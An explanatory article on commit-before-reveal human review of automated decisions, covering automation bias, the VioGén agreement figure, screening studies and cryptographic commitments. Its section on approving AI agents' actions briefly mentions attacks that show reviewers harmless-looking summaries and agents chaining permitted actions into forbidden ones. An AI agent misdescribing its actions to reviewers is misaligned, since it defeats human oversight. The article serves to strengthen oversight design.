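# Commit-before-reveal review: recording a human judgement before the machine's verdict is shown

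## Why agreement with a machine does not show that anyone checked

Commit-before-reveal review is a way of organising human review of automated decisions. A computer system has already answered a question about a case, such as whether a claim is valid, a scan shows a tumour or a woman is in danger, and a person must answer the same question before the decision takes effect. The person records an answer in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and only then sees the machine's answer.

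Most human review is verdict-first: the machine verdict (the system's label, score, flag or recommendation) is on the screen from the start, and the reviewer confirms or changes it. Governments and companies rely heavily on this kind of review as a safeguard, usually under the name "human in the loop", but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Verdict-first review also leaves little evidence of whether the oversight was reliable.

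### Three reviewers and one log

Suppose a housing-benefit office uses a model to sort claims into "eligible" and "not eligible", and an official has to confirm each result. The model marks one claim "not eligible". The applicant's income is over the limit, but only because of a single large deposit in March. Three officials each receive this claim to confirm.

Amara, Bruno and Celia each confirm the machine's verdict that an applicant is not eligible. Amara opens the bank statement, finds the employer's name beside the deposit, counts it as wages and adds up the year before confirming. Bruno opens the same statement and takes the deposit for income because he has already seen the verdict. Otherwise, he would have taken it for a loan from a relative and found the applicant eligible. Celia confirms without opening the statement.

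The office's log holds three entries, each with a claim number, the machine verdict and the word "confirmed". The entries are identical except for the officials' names and the time of day. Comparing them with the truth does not separate the officials either, because the verdict happened to be right and so all three were right. If the deposit had really been a loan, Amara would presumably have caught the model's mistake, while Bruno and Celia would both have let it through, and there would still be no difference in the log between Bruno and Celia.

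Celia was rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine verdict without examining the case. The phrase is ordinary English and did not originate in an experiment, but Ben Wagner's *Liable, but not in control?* (2019) gave the practice an academic name, "quasi-automation", for systems that include a person as little more than a rubber stamp. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer interrogates the evidence.

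Rubber-stamping describes what a reviewer does but not why. Celia may trust the model, or she may have two hundred claims left to review before lunch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example of workload pressure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review, and performance targets rewarded them for volume.

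One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants carry out a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that later work still distinguishes these two kinds of error, as errors of omission and errors of commission.

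Bruno's trouble is different, since he did look. In anchoring, a value or answer seen early pulls a later judgement towards it, whether or not the person trusts the source. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among people who had seen the 65, even though the number on the wheel plainly had nothing to do with the question. A machine's verdict can also be seen before the person judges, and unlike the wheel it has some real authority. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result in nearly Bruno's terms, saying that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

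### The 95% figure from Spain

The same puzzle arises on a large scale in a real agency's records. Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and a formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, from "no apreciado" (no appreciable risk) to extreme. The level determines what protection the police must give her. Officers may overrule the level, but the EDPS, citing an external audit, reports that they followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

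The 95% agreement figure is older than the audit it has been attributed to. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, credits the figure to Jorge Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. Eticas could not have counted how often officers agreed with the system, because the Ministry never gave it access to the system's data. A summary on Eticas' website, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, displays the 95% next to results from the auditors' own interviews, which may be why people took it for one of the audit's findings.

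The Ministry's own book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), also puts agreement at around 95% and cites the same thesis, whose author is listed among the book's collaborators. Officials again gave a figure of about 95% in New York Times reporting that The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) then described the figure as something the Times "found". It is unclear whether the officials had a newer count or were repeating the thesis.

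The figure is therefore reliable as an official order of magnitude, but its traceable source describes the system as it stood in 2014 or earlier. The Ministry replaced the questionnaires after trials in 2015 and 2016 and revised them again in 2019. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) then set up a successor, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025, some weeks before the EDPS published its remarks.

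Even if the 95% were exact and current, it would not show whether officers are using their own judgement or deferring to the system. González Álvarez and colleagues mention it while arguing that the estimate does not rest on a machine alone, since officers who know the case can correct it. Eticas takes it as a sign that officers are delegating their agency to the system. At one point, Eticas also misstates the figure as 95% of officers rather than 95% of assessments.

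The officer who reviews the level also answered the questionnaire, so a good deal of police work may already have gone into the result, and an officer who investigated thoroughly and filled in the form honestly should expect to agree with it most of the time. But agreeing also takes less effort than disagreeing. By the Ministry's account, the system summarises the answers, shows the automatic level and asks whether the officer agrees, and only an officer who disagrees has to choose another level and give reasons. Eticas adds that officers could raise the level but never lower it, which the Ministry's book does not mention. If that is right, an officer who thought a level too high could not record the disagreement, and the 95% agreement figure counts such officers as agreeing.

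One observation in the audit seems to me more telling than the headline figure — no, the report's evidence on workload is simply stronger.

[Drafting slip: delete the one-sentence paragraph directly above. The section continues here.]

The effect of workload is a better clue to whether officers checked the score than the headline figure is. Eticas cites research from 2020 which found that officers relied more on the automatic level as the pandemic increased their workload. A police station's workload has no obvious bearing on whether a score is correct, so a rise in agreement under pressure suggests less checking, though it does not show how many assessments went unchecked.

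The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. We can't tell whether officers working without a score would have put the same women at higher risk, because nobody recorded what the officers thought before the score appeared. The EDPS concludes only that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool and also raises doubts about whether the officers' judgement was their own, and the agreement figure doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

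### Override rates and review times

Counting disagreements does not show whether a reviewer checked the cases either. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50 and leaves no errors. A reviewer who overrides 50 verdicts at random has the same override rate, but on average corrects 2.5 errors and reverses 47.5 correct verdicts, which leaves 95 wrong decisions. Celia, who never opens a file and overrides nothing, leaves 50. The random reviewer therefore does more harm than Celia, though an auditor who counts overrides might rate the random reviewer higher.

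Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes an empty override of this kind. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection that the Guardia Civil had given a woman who reported her husband. VioGén had rated her risk as low, and the officers changed the rating to "no apreciado" without making further enquiries. (That they could lower it seems to conflict with Eticas' account of the rules, unless the rules had changed in between.) This case would count in a table of overrides as a human exercising independent judgement.

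A low override rate can also hide disagreement. Poland's job centres once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Staff had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Under such a manager, an employee could study a file, conclude that the algorithm was wrong, and still be logged as agreeing with it.

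*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This is an improvement, because a reviewer who never overrides a model with a 5% error rate is clearly missing errors. But the random reviewer above would pass that test, and the error rate is often unknown. In VioGén, for example, a high score triggers protection, so if no violence follows, either the score was wrong or the protection worked. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside the numbers.

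Review time has a more limited use. Four seconds on a thirty-page file is good evidence that nobody read it, but four minutes is poor evidence that somebody did, because the log measures only how long the file was open. Celia can open a file and answer her email, and Bruno, who read everything and was swayed anyway, may take longer than Amara. Cases also need different amounts of time. The EDPS observes that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence, and a quick decision may come from an expert working on an easy case.

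### Deciding first

A commit-before-reveal protocol supplies the missing information by recording what the reviewer would have decided alone. The system withholds the machine's verdict until the reviewer has sealed a first decision. The reviewer then sees the verdict and either keeps the first decision or changes it. A change is called a revision, and whatever stands at the end is the final decision. In the housing-benefit office, Amara's first decision would be "not eligible", so her agreement with the model would be a match between two separately recorded answers. Bruno's would be "eligible", and if he switched to the model's answer after seeing it, the log would show the change. Celia could still guess her first decision, but she could no longer copy it from the model.

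Psychologists used commit-before-reveal procedures long before anyone applied them to AI. In a judge-advisor study, one participant, the judge, makes a decision, and another, the advisor, offers a recommendation. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), compared judges who chose before receiving advice with judges who received the advice first. In many later studies, the judge gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a second estimate, because the difference between the two estimates shows how far the advice moved the judge.

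A related idea comes from research on diagnostic error. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry argued that doctors should train themselves to interrupt their own thinking at the points where it is known to go wrong. For instance, a doctor who has found one fracture makes a rule of searching for a second. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to software in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using the interface to interrupt the user's thinking. One of their designs required people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion.

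Writers on oversight have since proposed the same method. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record an independent judgement before the recommendation appears and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, so they could not agree just by clicking, as VioGén allowed. The EDPS suggests asking operators to decide before they see the machine's output as a way to detect automation bias, but only in tasks that are not time-sensitive. Reviewers who decide without the verdict must do the whole assessment themselves, and much of the machine's appeal was that it would save them that work.

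## The protocol step by step

Suppose the housing-benefit office adopts a commit-before-reveal protocol, and the claim with the large March deposit goes to Bruno. At 9:02 the model processes the claim and returns "not eligible", and the system stores that verdict where Bruno cannot see it. At 10:15 he opens the file and finds the application form, the bank statements, the income rules and an empty form for his own answer. He thinks the deposit is a loan from a relative, so he enters "eligible" and seals the entry. The office can protect the sealed entry with access controls, hashes and timestamps.

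Then the machine's verdict appears, and Bruno sees that the model counted the March deposit and put the applicant over the income limit. He goes back to the statement, notices the employer's name beside the deposit and changes his answer to "not eligible". The system stores this final decision and his reason next to the first decision, without overwriting anything. The office then writes to the applicant.

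Storing the verdict early protects the record from tampering by the office as well as by Bruno. If the office ran the model only after he had sealed his answer, someone could rerun it until its verdict matched his.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose nearly the same sequence for accountants who work with a language model. The accountant records an estimate while the model's output is hidden. The output then appears, with a source for each claim. The accountant rates agreement with it on a seven-point scale, notes any evidence that either the accountant or the model overlooked and where their reasoning differs, and signs a conclusion, which need not match the model's. A small program checks the log and rejects it if a step is missing or out of order, for example if the model's output came before the estimate or if anything follows the signed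 conclusion. Two events can have the same timestamp, so a working system also needs to number them. Huang and colleagues have not tested the protocol with accountants and leave open whether it improves judgement.

### What goes into the record

Bruno's claim leaves three sets of entries.

| | Machine verdict | First decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | not eligible | eligible | not eligible |
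| Confidence | 91% | 70% | 95% |
| Reason | yearly income is over the limit | the deposit is a family loan, and income is under the limit without it | the payer is the applicant's employer, so the deposit is wages |
| Location of the finding | March bank statement, deposit of 12 March | March bank statement, deposit of 12 March | the payer's name beside the same deposit |
| Time | 9:02 | 10:24 | 10:31 |

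The log must also include the claim number, Bruno's identity, the model version, the versions of the documents he saw, the time he opened the file and the time the verdict appeared on his screen.

Recording confidence can show that the verdict influenced a reviewer even when his answer stayed the same. If Bruno had first answered "not eligible" at 55% and then gone up to 95% on seeing the verdict, his answers would show no revision, although the verdict had removed most of his doubt. The model's own 91% needs more caution. Huang and colleagues say such a number should not be called calibrated (matching how often the model is right) unless it has been tested on separate cases with known answers. In their proposed workflow, the model lists missing information and unresolved assumptions instead of giving a percentage.

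The location matters because two answers can match by accident. A radiologist and a program may both call a mammogram suspicious, the radiologist because of the left breast and the program because of the right, and a log without locations would record that as agreement. For a figure from a table in a company's accounts, Huang and colleagues ask for the document, version, page, table, row, column, period and currency.

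Bruno also has to seal his reason with his answer. If he could write it after seeing the model's verdict, he might adopt the model's reason without meaning to. Each field should therefore have its own timestamp, unless the system seals all of them at once, as it does here.

The form for the final decision should let the reviewer withhold a conclusion. Huang and colleagues give a made-up example of a bank with loans of 1,000,000, a 3% probability of default and a 40% loss on each default. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000. The final entry includes that number but no conclusion about how much the bank should set aside, because nobody has established whether the forecasts behind the number are adequate. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the 12,000 would be unable to record that doubt.

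None of these fields guarantees a good decision. Huang and colleagues' program can check that a reason exists and that its sources are on file, but not whether the reason is good.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the share of decisions that have a record from before the verdict, along with the rate of disagreement. If officials can skip the first step when the office is busy, they will probably skip it on the days when checking is weakest, and the remaining records will make the office look better than it is.

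### What to withhold besides the verdict

Hiding the words "not eligible" achieves little if the rest of the screen reveals the verdict. A score reveals it if the reviewer knows the cut-off. A highlight on the March deposit shows Bruno which line influenced the model's verdict, and with a claim this close to the limit, he can guess why. A model-written summary of the file can also reveal the verdict.

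In an experiment reported in *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared three displays that disclosed different amounts of information to people judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw only the evidence for that answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer.

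The evidence came as a weight for each feature of the house, such as its age or location. The weight of a feature *x* for an answer *h* is

log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ],

so it is positive if the feature is more common among houses with that price than among the others, and negative if it is less common. The model adds up the weights for each price. If it treats the three prices as equally likely to begin with, it can then pick the price with the highest total. Suppose the totals are −1.2 for "low", 0.3 for "medium" and 1.1 for "high". The model's answer is "high", and anyone who can add up the weights on the screen knows it. Le and colleagues had balanced their data so that the three prices were equally common, so the shortcut was available in their experiment.

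Their design was meant to help people weigh evidence, not to test whether they had judged alone. People who saw the evidence for all three prices decided more accurately than people who saw the recommendation. But in a commit-before-reveal protocol, such a display should come after the first decision.

Queue order is easier to overlook. If the office sorts its claims by the model's score, Bruno can tell a good deal about a claim from how early in the day it reaches him. A random order solves this, but it is a drawback if the office wanted to deal with the riskiest claims first.

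The hardest thing to hide from reviewers is why they were given a case. Suppose the model marks 100 of 1,000 claims "not eligible" and officials review only those 100. Any official who knows this rule will know the verdict on opening the file. The office could mix in 100 claims chosen at random from the other 900, but half of the claims in the queue would still be marked "not eligible", compared with a tenth of all claims. To give no hint of the verdict, the office has to review either every claim or a random sample of all claims. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten marked "not eligible", so it would be an inefficient method for an office that mainly wants to catch wrongful refusals.

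### Why the machine must not see the reviewer's answer

The model also has to produce its verdict without access to Bruno's judgement. Suppose he types "looks like a family loan" into the case notes, and a language model then reads the whole file, including the notes. If the model finds the applicant eligible, it may only be repeating Bruno's view, but he will take its agreement as confirmation. In a clinical trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's answer did move towards the clinician's.

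If the office computes the verdict before Bruno opens the file, his judgement cannot influence it. If a new document arrives later, the office can run the model again on the evidence alone and store the result as a new version beside the old one. Bruno can still challenge the model's verdict after the reveal. Huang and colleagues allow such exchanges but record them as separate entries, so that any answer the model changes in response does not replace its original output.

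### Variants of the protocol

Several designs make people think before they see a machine's answer but do not ask them to commit to anything. Le and colleagues list some that earlier researchers tried, in which people see the recommendation only if they request it or only after waiting 30 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend letting users decide whether and when to see the AI's output. These designs may well reduce deference, but they leave no first decision to compare with the final one.

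Protocols that record a first decision differ mainly in what happens next. In the simplest variant, which Bruno's office uses, the reviewer may revise that decision. This let Bruno correct a real mistake, but it would also have let him give in to a wrong verdict. The log must include his reason and its location to help distinguish the two cases. A reviewer may also cling to a first answer because it is already on record. Huang and colleagues themselves note that a person's initial error can become an anchor.

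The office could instead make the first decision binding. The machine's verdict would then be used only for later comparison, and nobody could suspect Bruno of following it. But the office would pay a claim it could have known was wrong. I expect few hospitals would accept such a rule for a suspected tumour. The rule makes more sense in training, or when reviewers decide past cases again as an exercise.

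A third person can settle disagreements. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a breast-screening service that used human arbitration. Two radiologists read the mammograms as usual, an AI system served as an additional reader, and the cases it flagged went to arbitration. Using the AI system this way helped the service detect additional cancers.

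The number of claims a colleague must review depends on how often Bruno and the model err. Suppose Bruno gets 10% of yes-or-no claims wrong, the model gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of claims, so 140 out of 1,000 go to a colleague. In another five, both are wrong, and nobody looks again because they agree. There will be more of these shared mistakes if Bruno and the model tend to get the same claims wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements to look for rubber-stamping, which could also find some of these mistakes.

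The colleague must also judge the claim independently. If Amara receives it with both answers attached, she is doing verdict-first review with two verdicts. She should seal her own decision before she sees either answer, although she will already know that the case is in dispute.

The last variant shows the machine's verdict only when it conflicts with the reviewer's first decision. This saves time, since reviewers see nothing more in the many cases where they and the machine agree. However, a reviewer who knows how the system works can still take the absence of an alert as approval.

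### The safety net in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study in the German breast-screening programme, used this last variant on a large scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the programme, two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists in the study could choose for each case whether to use a viewer with AI support. Vara, which employs some of the paper's authors, makes the viewer.

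The viewer has a "safety net" for examinations that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist calls them unsuspicious, the viewer shows an alert and marks the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to reconsider and accept or reject the suggestion.

At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 of the women. The AI rated 3,959 of these examinations as highly suspicious. The alert appears only after a radiologist using the viewer has called the images unsuspicious, so it appeared in 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of those 2,233 cases, a little under half. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer, about an eighth of the 1,679 cancers found in the group.

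Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That seems too strong to me. Each woman had two readers, and one suspicious reading was enough to call a conference, so the other radiologist may have caught some of the 204 anyway. We also don't know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, though they planned to examine these in a follow-up after two to three years. We can't tell from this study how much was gained by holding back the marked regions until after the first reading, because no group of radiologists saw them from the start.

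Radiologists also had some AI information before the first reading. The paper describes this reading as made "without any further AI support", and "further" matters because a second feature of the viewer tagged examinations "normal" when the AI rated them highly unsuspicious. The tag was visible in the worklist before the radiologist opened the images. It appeared on 59% of the examinations in the AI group, and never on those covered by the safety net. Before reading a case that might trigger an alert, a radiologist could therefore see that the AI had not tagged it normal.

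Doctors found cancer far less often in examinations with the tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations, or about one in 7,700, and 1,659 among the 105,848 untagged ones, or about one in 64. (The tag may have made radiologists less likely to find a cancer, so the true gap could be smaller.) A missing tag was a much weaker sign that an alert was coming, since only 3.7% of the untagged examinations were in the safety net. The radiologists therefore knew which cases the AI had tagged as harmless, but not its most serious verdict or where it had found something.

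Some of them acted on this by reading the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which had a separate tab for those examinations, and then switching to their ordinary software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. The habit distorted the comparison between the groups so badly that Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

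The tag was meant to speed up reading, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. This may be reasonable for a screening programme, but it limits the use of the first readings as evidence of independent judgement. Only the decision about the marked region came before the reveal, and by then the AI had already influenced the reader's general impression of the case.

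### Two working examples from 2026

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, the language-learning company, used the protocol to relabel sentences in 11 languages for nine attributes of the speaker, such as "adult", "parent" or "vegetarian". Duolingo's app assigns sentences to cartoon characters, and a child character should not say "my grandchildren are playing". One trained annotator per language made the first judgement before the model's outputs were revealed. A senior expert then did random audits and reviewed selected cases in which the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood.

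This is the third-person variant with a tie-break in favour of the human. The tie-break keeps a persuasive model from deciding doubtful cases, but it also preserves the annotator's mistakes where the evidence is thin. Gao and colleagues compared the company's older labels with the final ones and found that the earlier annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the sentences that deserved one. The model was still useful because it caught some of these missed sentences.

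The project also shows how a model can influence annotators before their first judgement. A language model helped draft the annotators' guidelines, although human experts reviewed and consolidated its suggestions. Gao and colleagues also chose about twice as many sentences where the model contradicted the old label as sentences where it agreed. An annotator who knew that ratio and could see the old label could have guessed the model's answer correctly about two times in three by reversing the label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a set of hard cases and not an unbiased sample. With only one annotator per language, they also had little means of measuring how much two people would have agreed without a model.

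The other example is the University of Glasgow's risk-of-bias appraisals, in which a reviewer reads a published study and judges whether the way the researchers ran it could have distorted the result, for instance because too many participants dropped out. The task suits the protocol well because the answer is usually one of a few grades, such as low or high risk, and the reviewer can point to the passage that supports it. People who compile systematic reviews are also used to judging a study separately from a colleague and comparing judgements afterwards, so they have little new to learn when working this way with a machine.

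### Approving an AI agent's action

The protocol reaches a limit when the machine proposes an action. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a file system, and often has to ask a person before taking a risky step. Suppose an agent in the housing-benefit office proposes to send an applicant a letter and stop the payments. Celia has to read the letter before she can approve it, and the proposal already contains the machine's answer about what to do.

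The office can still have a second model check whether the letter follows the rules, store the result and show Celia only the letter and the claim. She seals "approve" or "deny", then sees the second model's verdict and makes her final decision. The agent waits until she has decided. If she and the second model agree, the log contains two separate judgements on whether the action should go ahead. It does not show what Celia would have done with the claim if the agent had proposed something else or nothing at all.

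Sometimes the office can ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Celia could do this for a benefit claim, because she can answer "what should happen to these payments?" without seeing a proposal. It would hardly work for the fortieth command in a programming job, because the user has no plan of their own at that level of detail.

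Celia must also see enough to make a judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Agents' own descriptions of their actions can't replace this information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

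Reviewers sometimes need to see more than a single action. An agent may be allowed to open a confidential file and allowed to send email, and still do harm by doing one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents' requests, using four different displays. Two of the displays contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier steps by time and the other linked them to show their combined consequences. The links may help reviewers, but if a model chooses them, they may also suggest that something is wrong before the reviewer has decided. A cautious design would show the list before the first decision and the links after it, although some people would then miss the connection the first time.

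The request itself is also a clue, as it was with the benefit claims. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. Anyone who receives a request therefore knows that the software classified the action as neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden. Sending every action to a person would remove the clue, but people already receive too many requests. In 80 of the 290 reports about file systems, users had turned the prompts off, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Requiring a sealed decision for each request would add to the load, so an office would have to reserve the full protocol for actions that are hard to undo, plus perhaps a few routine ones chosen at random.

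## Sealing the decision with access controls, hashes and timestamps

The simplest way to seal Bruno's first decision is to have a server withhold the machine verdict until it has saved his answer and locked it against edits. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, then shows the two side by side.

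This is enough for an office that wants to know how its own officials work, but it is weaker evidence for an outsider, such as an applicant whose claim Bruno refused. She has to trust the programmers who wrote the release rule, the administrators who can edit the database and whoever sets the server's clock. An administrator could change Bruno's first decision from "eligible" to "not eligible", which would make it look as if he had agreed with the machine all along. Chueayen, in a 2026 proposal for signed receipts of AI decisions, points out that the party whose decision is in question often produced the record too.

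Cryptography can reduce how much the applicant has to take on trust, though some trust always remains.

### How a commitment works

A commitment scheme lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper about a market for AI services, compares it to sending a locked box and then the key.

A hash function, written H, can seal the decision. It turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a text from its hash unless the text is easy to guess.

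To commit Bruno to his first decision, his computer picks a large random number, the nonce, and computes

C = H(decision, case number, reviewer identity, nonce).

Bruno hands over C and keeps the nonce and the decision secret. Later he opens the commitment by disclosing both. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with C. If the two differ, Bruno has changed something. The program must mark where each field ends. If it ran them together, claim 12 with official 34 and claim 123 with official 4 would both become "1234" and could give the same hash.

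*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. A commitment C is hiding if it leaks nothing about the value inside, and binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different values. The hash function makes C binding. To cheat, Bruno would have to find one nonce for "eligible" and another for "not eligible" that produce the same C, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit hash.

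A commitment hides the decision only if it includes a nonce. Suppose Celia has to approve or reject a letter, and the office leaves the nonce out. Her commitment C is then H(decision, case number, "Celia"). The case number and her name are not secret, so anyone who sees C can compute the hash once with "approve" and once with "reject" and see which result equals C. A better hash function would not prevent this. If the form also asks for her confidence as a whole percentage, there are 202 possible combinations, which a laptop can still check instantly.

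A random 128-bit nonce creates about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each answer. A machine trying a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

### Coin flipping by telephone

Commitment schemes go back to Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads over the telephone and Alice tosses the coin, she can tell him he lost even if the coin lands heads.

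In the simple version of Blum's solution, Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f*(*x*), where *f* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether *x* is even or odd, which he cannot tell from *f*(*x*). Alice then sends him *x*, and he checks that it gives the same *f*(*x*), so she cannot change her number after hearing his guess.

Blum saw that a function could be hard to reverse and still reveal whether *x* is even. His full protocol therefore uses a number *n*, the product of two 80-digit primes that Bob chooses. Alice squares her *x*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. Several numbers between 1 and *n* give the same remainder, half of them of one type and half of another. Bob therefore learns nothing from the remainder about which type Alice picked, and he has to guess. Alice could switch to a number of the other type only if she could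 factor *n*.

Blum also wrote a procedure for settling disputes, precise enough for a computer to act as the judge. Alice and Bob sign their messages, and the judge collects them, checks the arithmetic and makes the parties finish if one of them quit after disliking the result. Blum set a five-year limit on lawsuits, partly because he did not expect the factors of *n* to stay secret for longer. An office that keeps its records for decades has a similar problem, since a hash function that is safe today may later become unsafe. It would have to reseal old records with a newer function before the old one failed.

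### Sealing both answers

Bruno's commitment stops him and the office from rewriting his first decision, but the office could still rewrite the machine's verdict. In the two-sided version, the office also commits to that verdict. The steps for Bruno's claim are as follows.

1. At 9:02 the model returns "not eligible". The office computes M, a hash of the verdict, the case number, the model version and a nonce of its own. Bruno receives M when he opens the file.
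2. At 10:24 Bruno commits to "eligible" and his reason. His hash also covers the office's commitment: C = H(decision, reason, case number, reviewer identity, M, nonce).
3. The office opens M. Bruno sees the verdict, and his computer checks it against M.
4. Bruno opens C, so the office can read and check his first decision.
5. At 10:31 he signs his final decision, which doesn't need hiding.

An auditor can recompute both hashes and compare them with the log. Nobody could have computed C without already having M, so the auditor also knows that the office had settled on a verdict before Bruno committed.

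This stops the office from later swapping the verdict for one that agrees with Bruno, because the new verdict would not match M. Preparing a commitment for each of the two possible verdicts would not help the office either, because Bruno's hash includes the commitment he received.

M needs the nonce because without it Bruno could hash "eligible" and "not eligible" himself and work out the machine's verdict before deciding.

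M fixes the verdict but does not show which model produced it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an insurance company that commits to the model itself during an audit. The company can then prove to each customer that an answer came from that model, without disclosing how the model works. But in the paper's workflow, the company receives the audit data before it commits, so the commitment alone cannot rule out that the company tailored its model to pass.

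Either side can also refuse to open its commitment. Bruno might see the verdict, realise that his first decision looks foolish and claim that his computer lost the nonce. Blum left such cases to the judge. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a framework in which auditors vote on parts of an AI system's reasoning and forfeit a deposit if they commit to a vote but never reveal it. The housing-benefit office could instead give a copy of each nonce to an outside custodian, or count every unopened commitment as a failed review.

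### Copying a colleague's commitment

Suppose Amara and Celia must judge the same claim independently, and the office leaves the reviewer's identity out of the hash. Celia sees Amara's commitment arrive and submits the same string as her own, even though she can't read the decision behind it. When Amara reveals her decision and nonce, Celia repeats them, and they match the hash she copied.

OpenZeppelin (2020), a security company, found this flaw when it audited the voting system of UMA, a platform for financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. When a contract needs a price that people may dispute, holders of UMA's token vote on it. The system rewards those who vote with the majority, which gives voters a reason to copy someone influential instead of looking up the price. UMA tried to prevent copying by having voters submit hashes first and reveal their votes later. UMA's *Voting* guide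 gives each phase 24 hours. But the hash was not tied to a particular voter, so a voter could copy someone else's hash without knowing the vote behind it.

UMA fixed the flaw by including the context in the hash. According to UMA's *VotingV2* documentation, the hash now covers the price, the nonce, the voter's address, the time, the voting round and an identifier for the question. Under the same rule, Celia could not use Amara's string as her own, because the hash would be checked with Celia's name and would not match. Including the case number would stop Bruno from using one commitment for several claims. UMA also warns voters there never to reuse a nonce. Opening a vote makes its nonce public, and anyone who expects the voter to reuse it can test likely prices against the voter's next hash.

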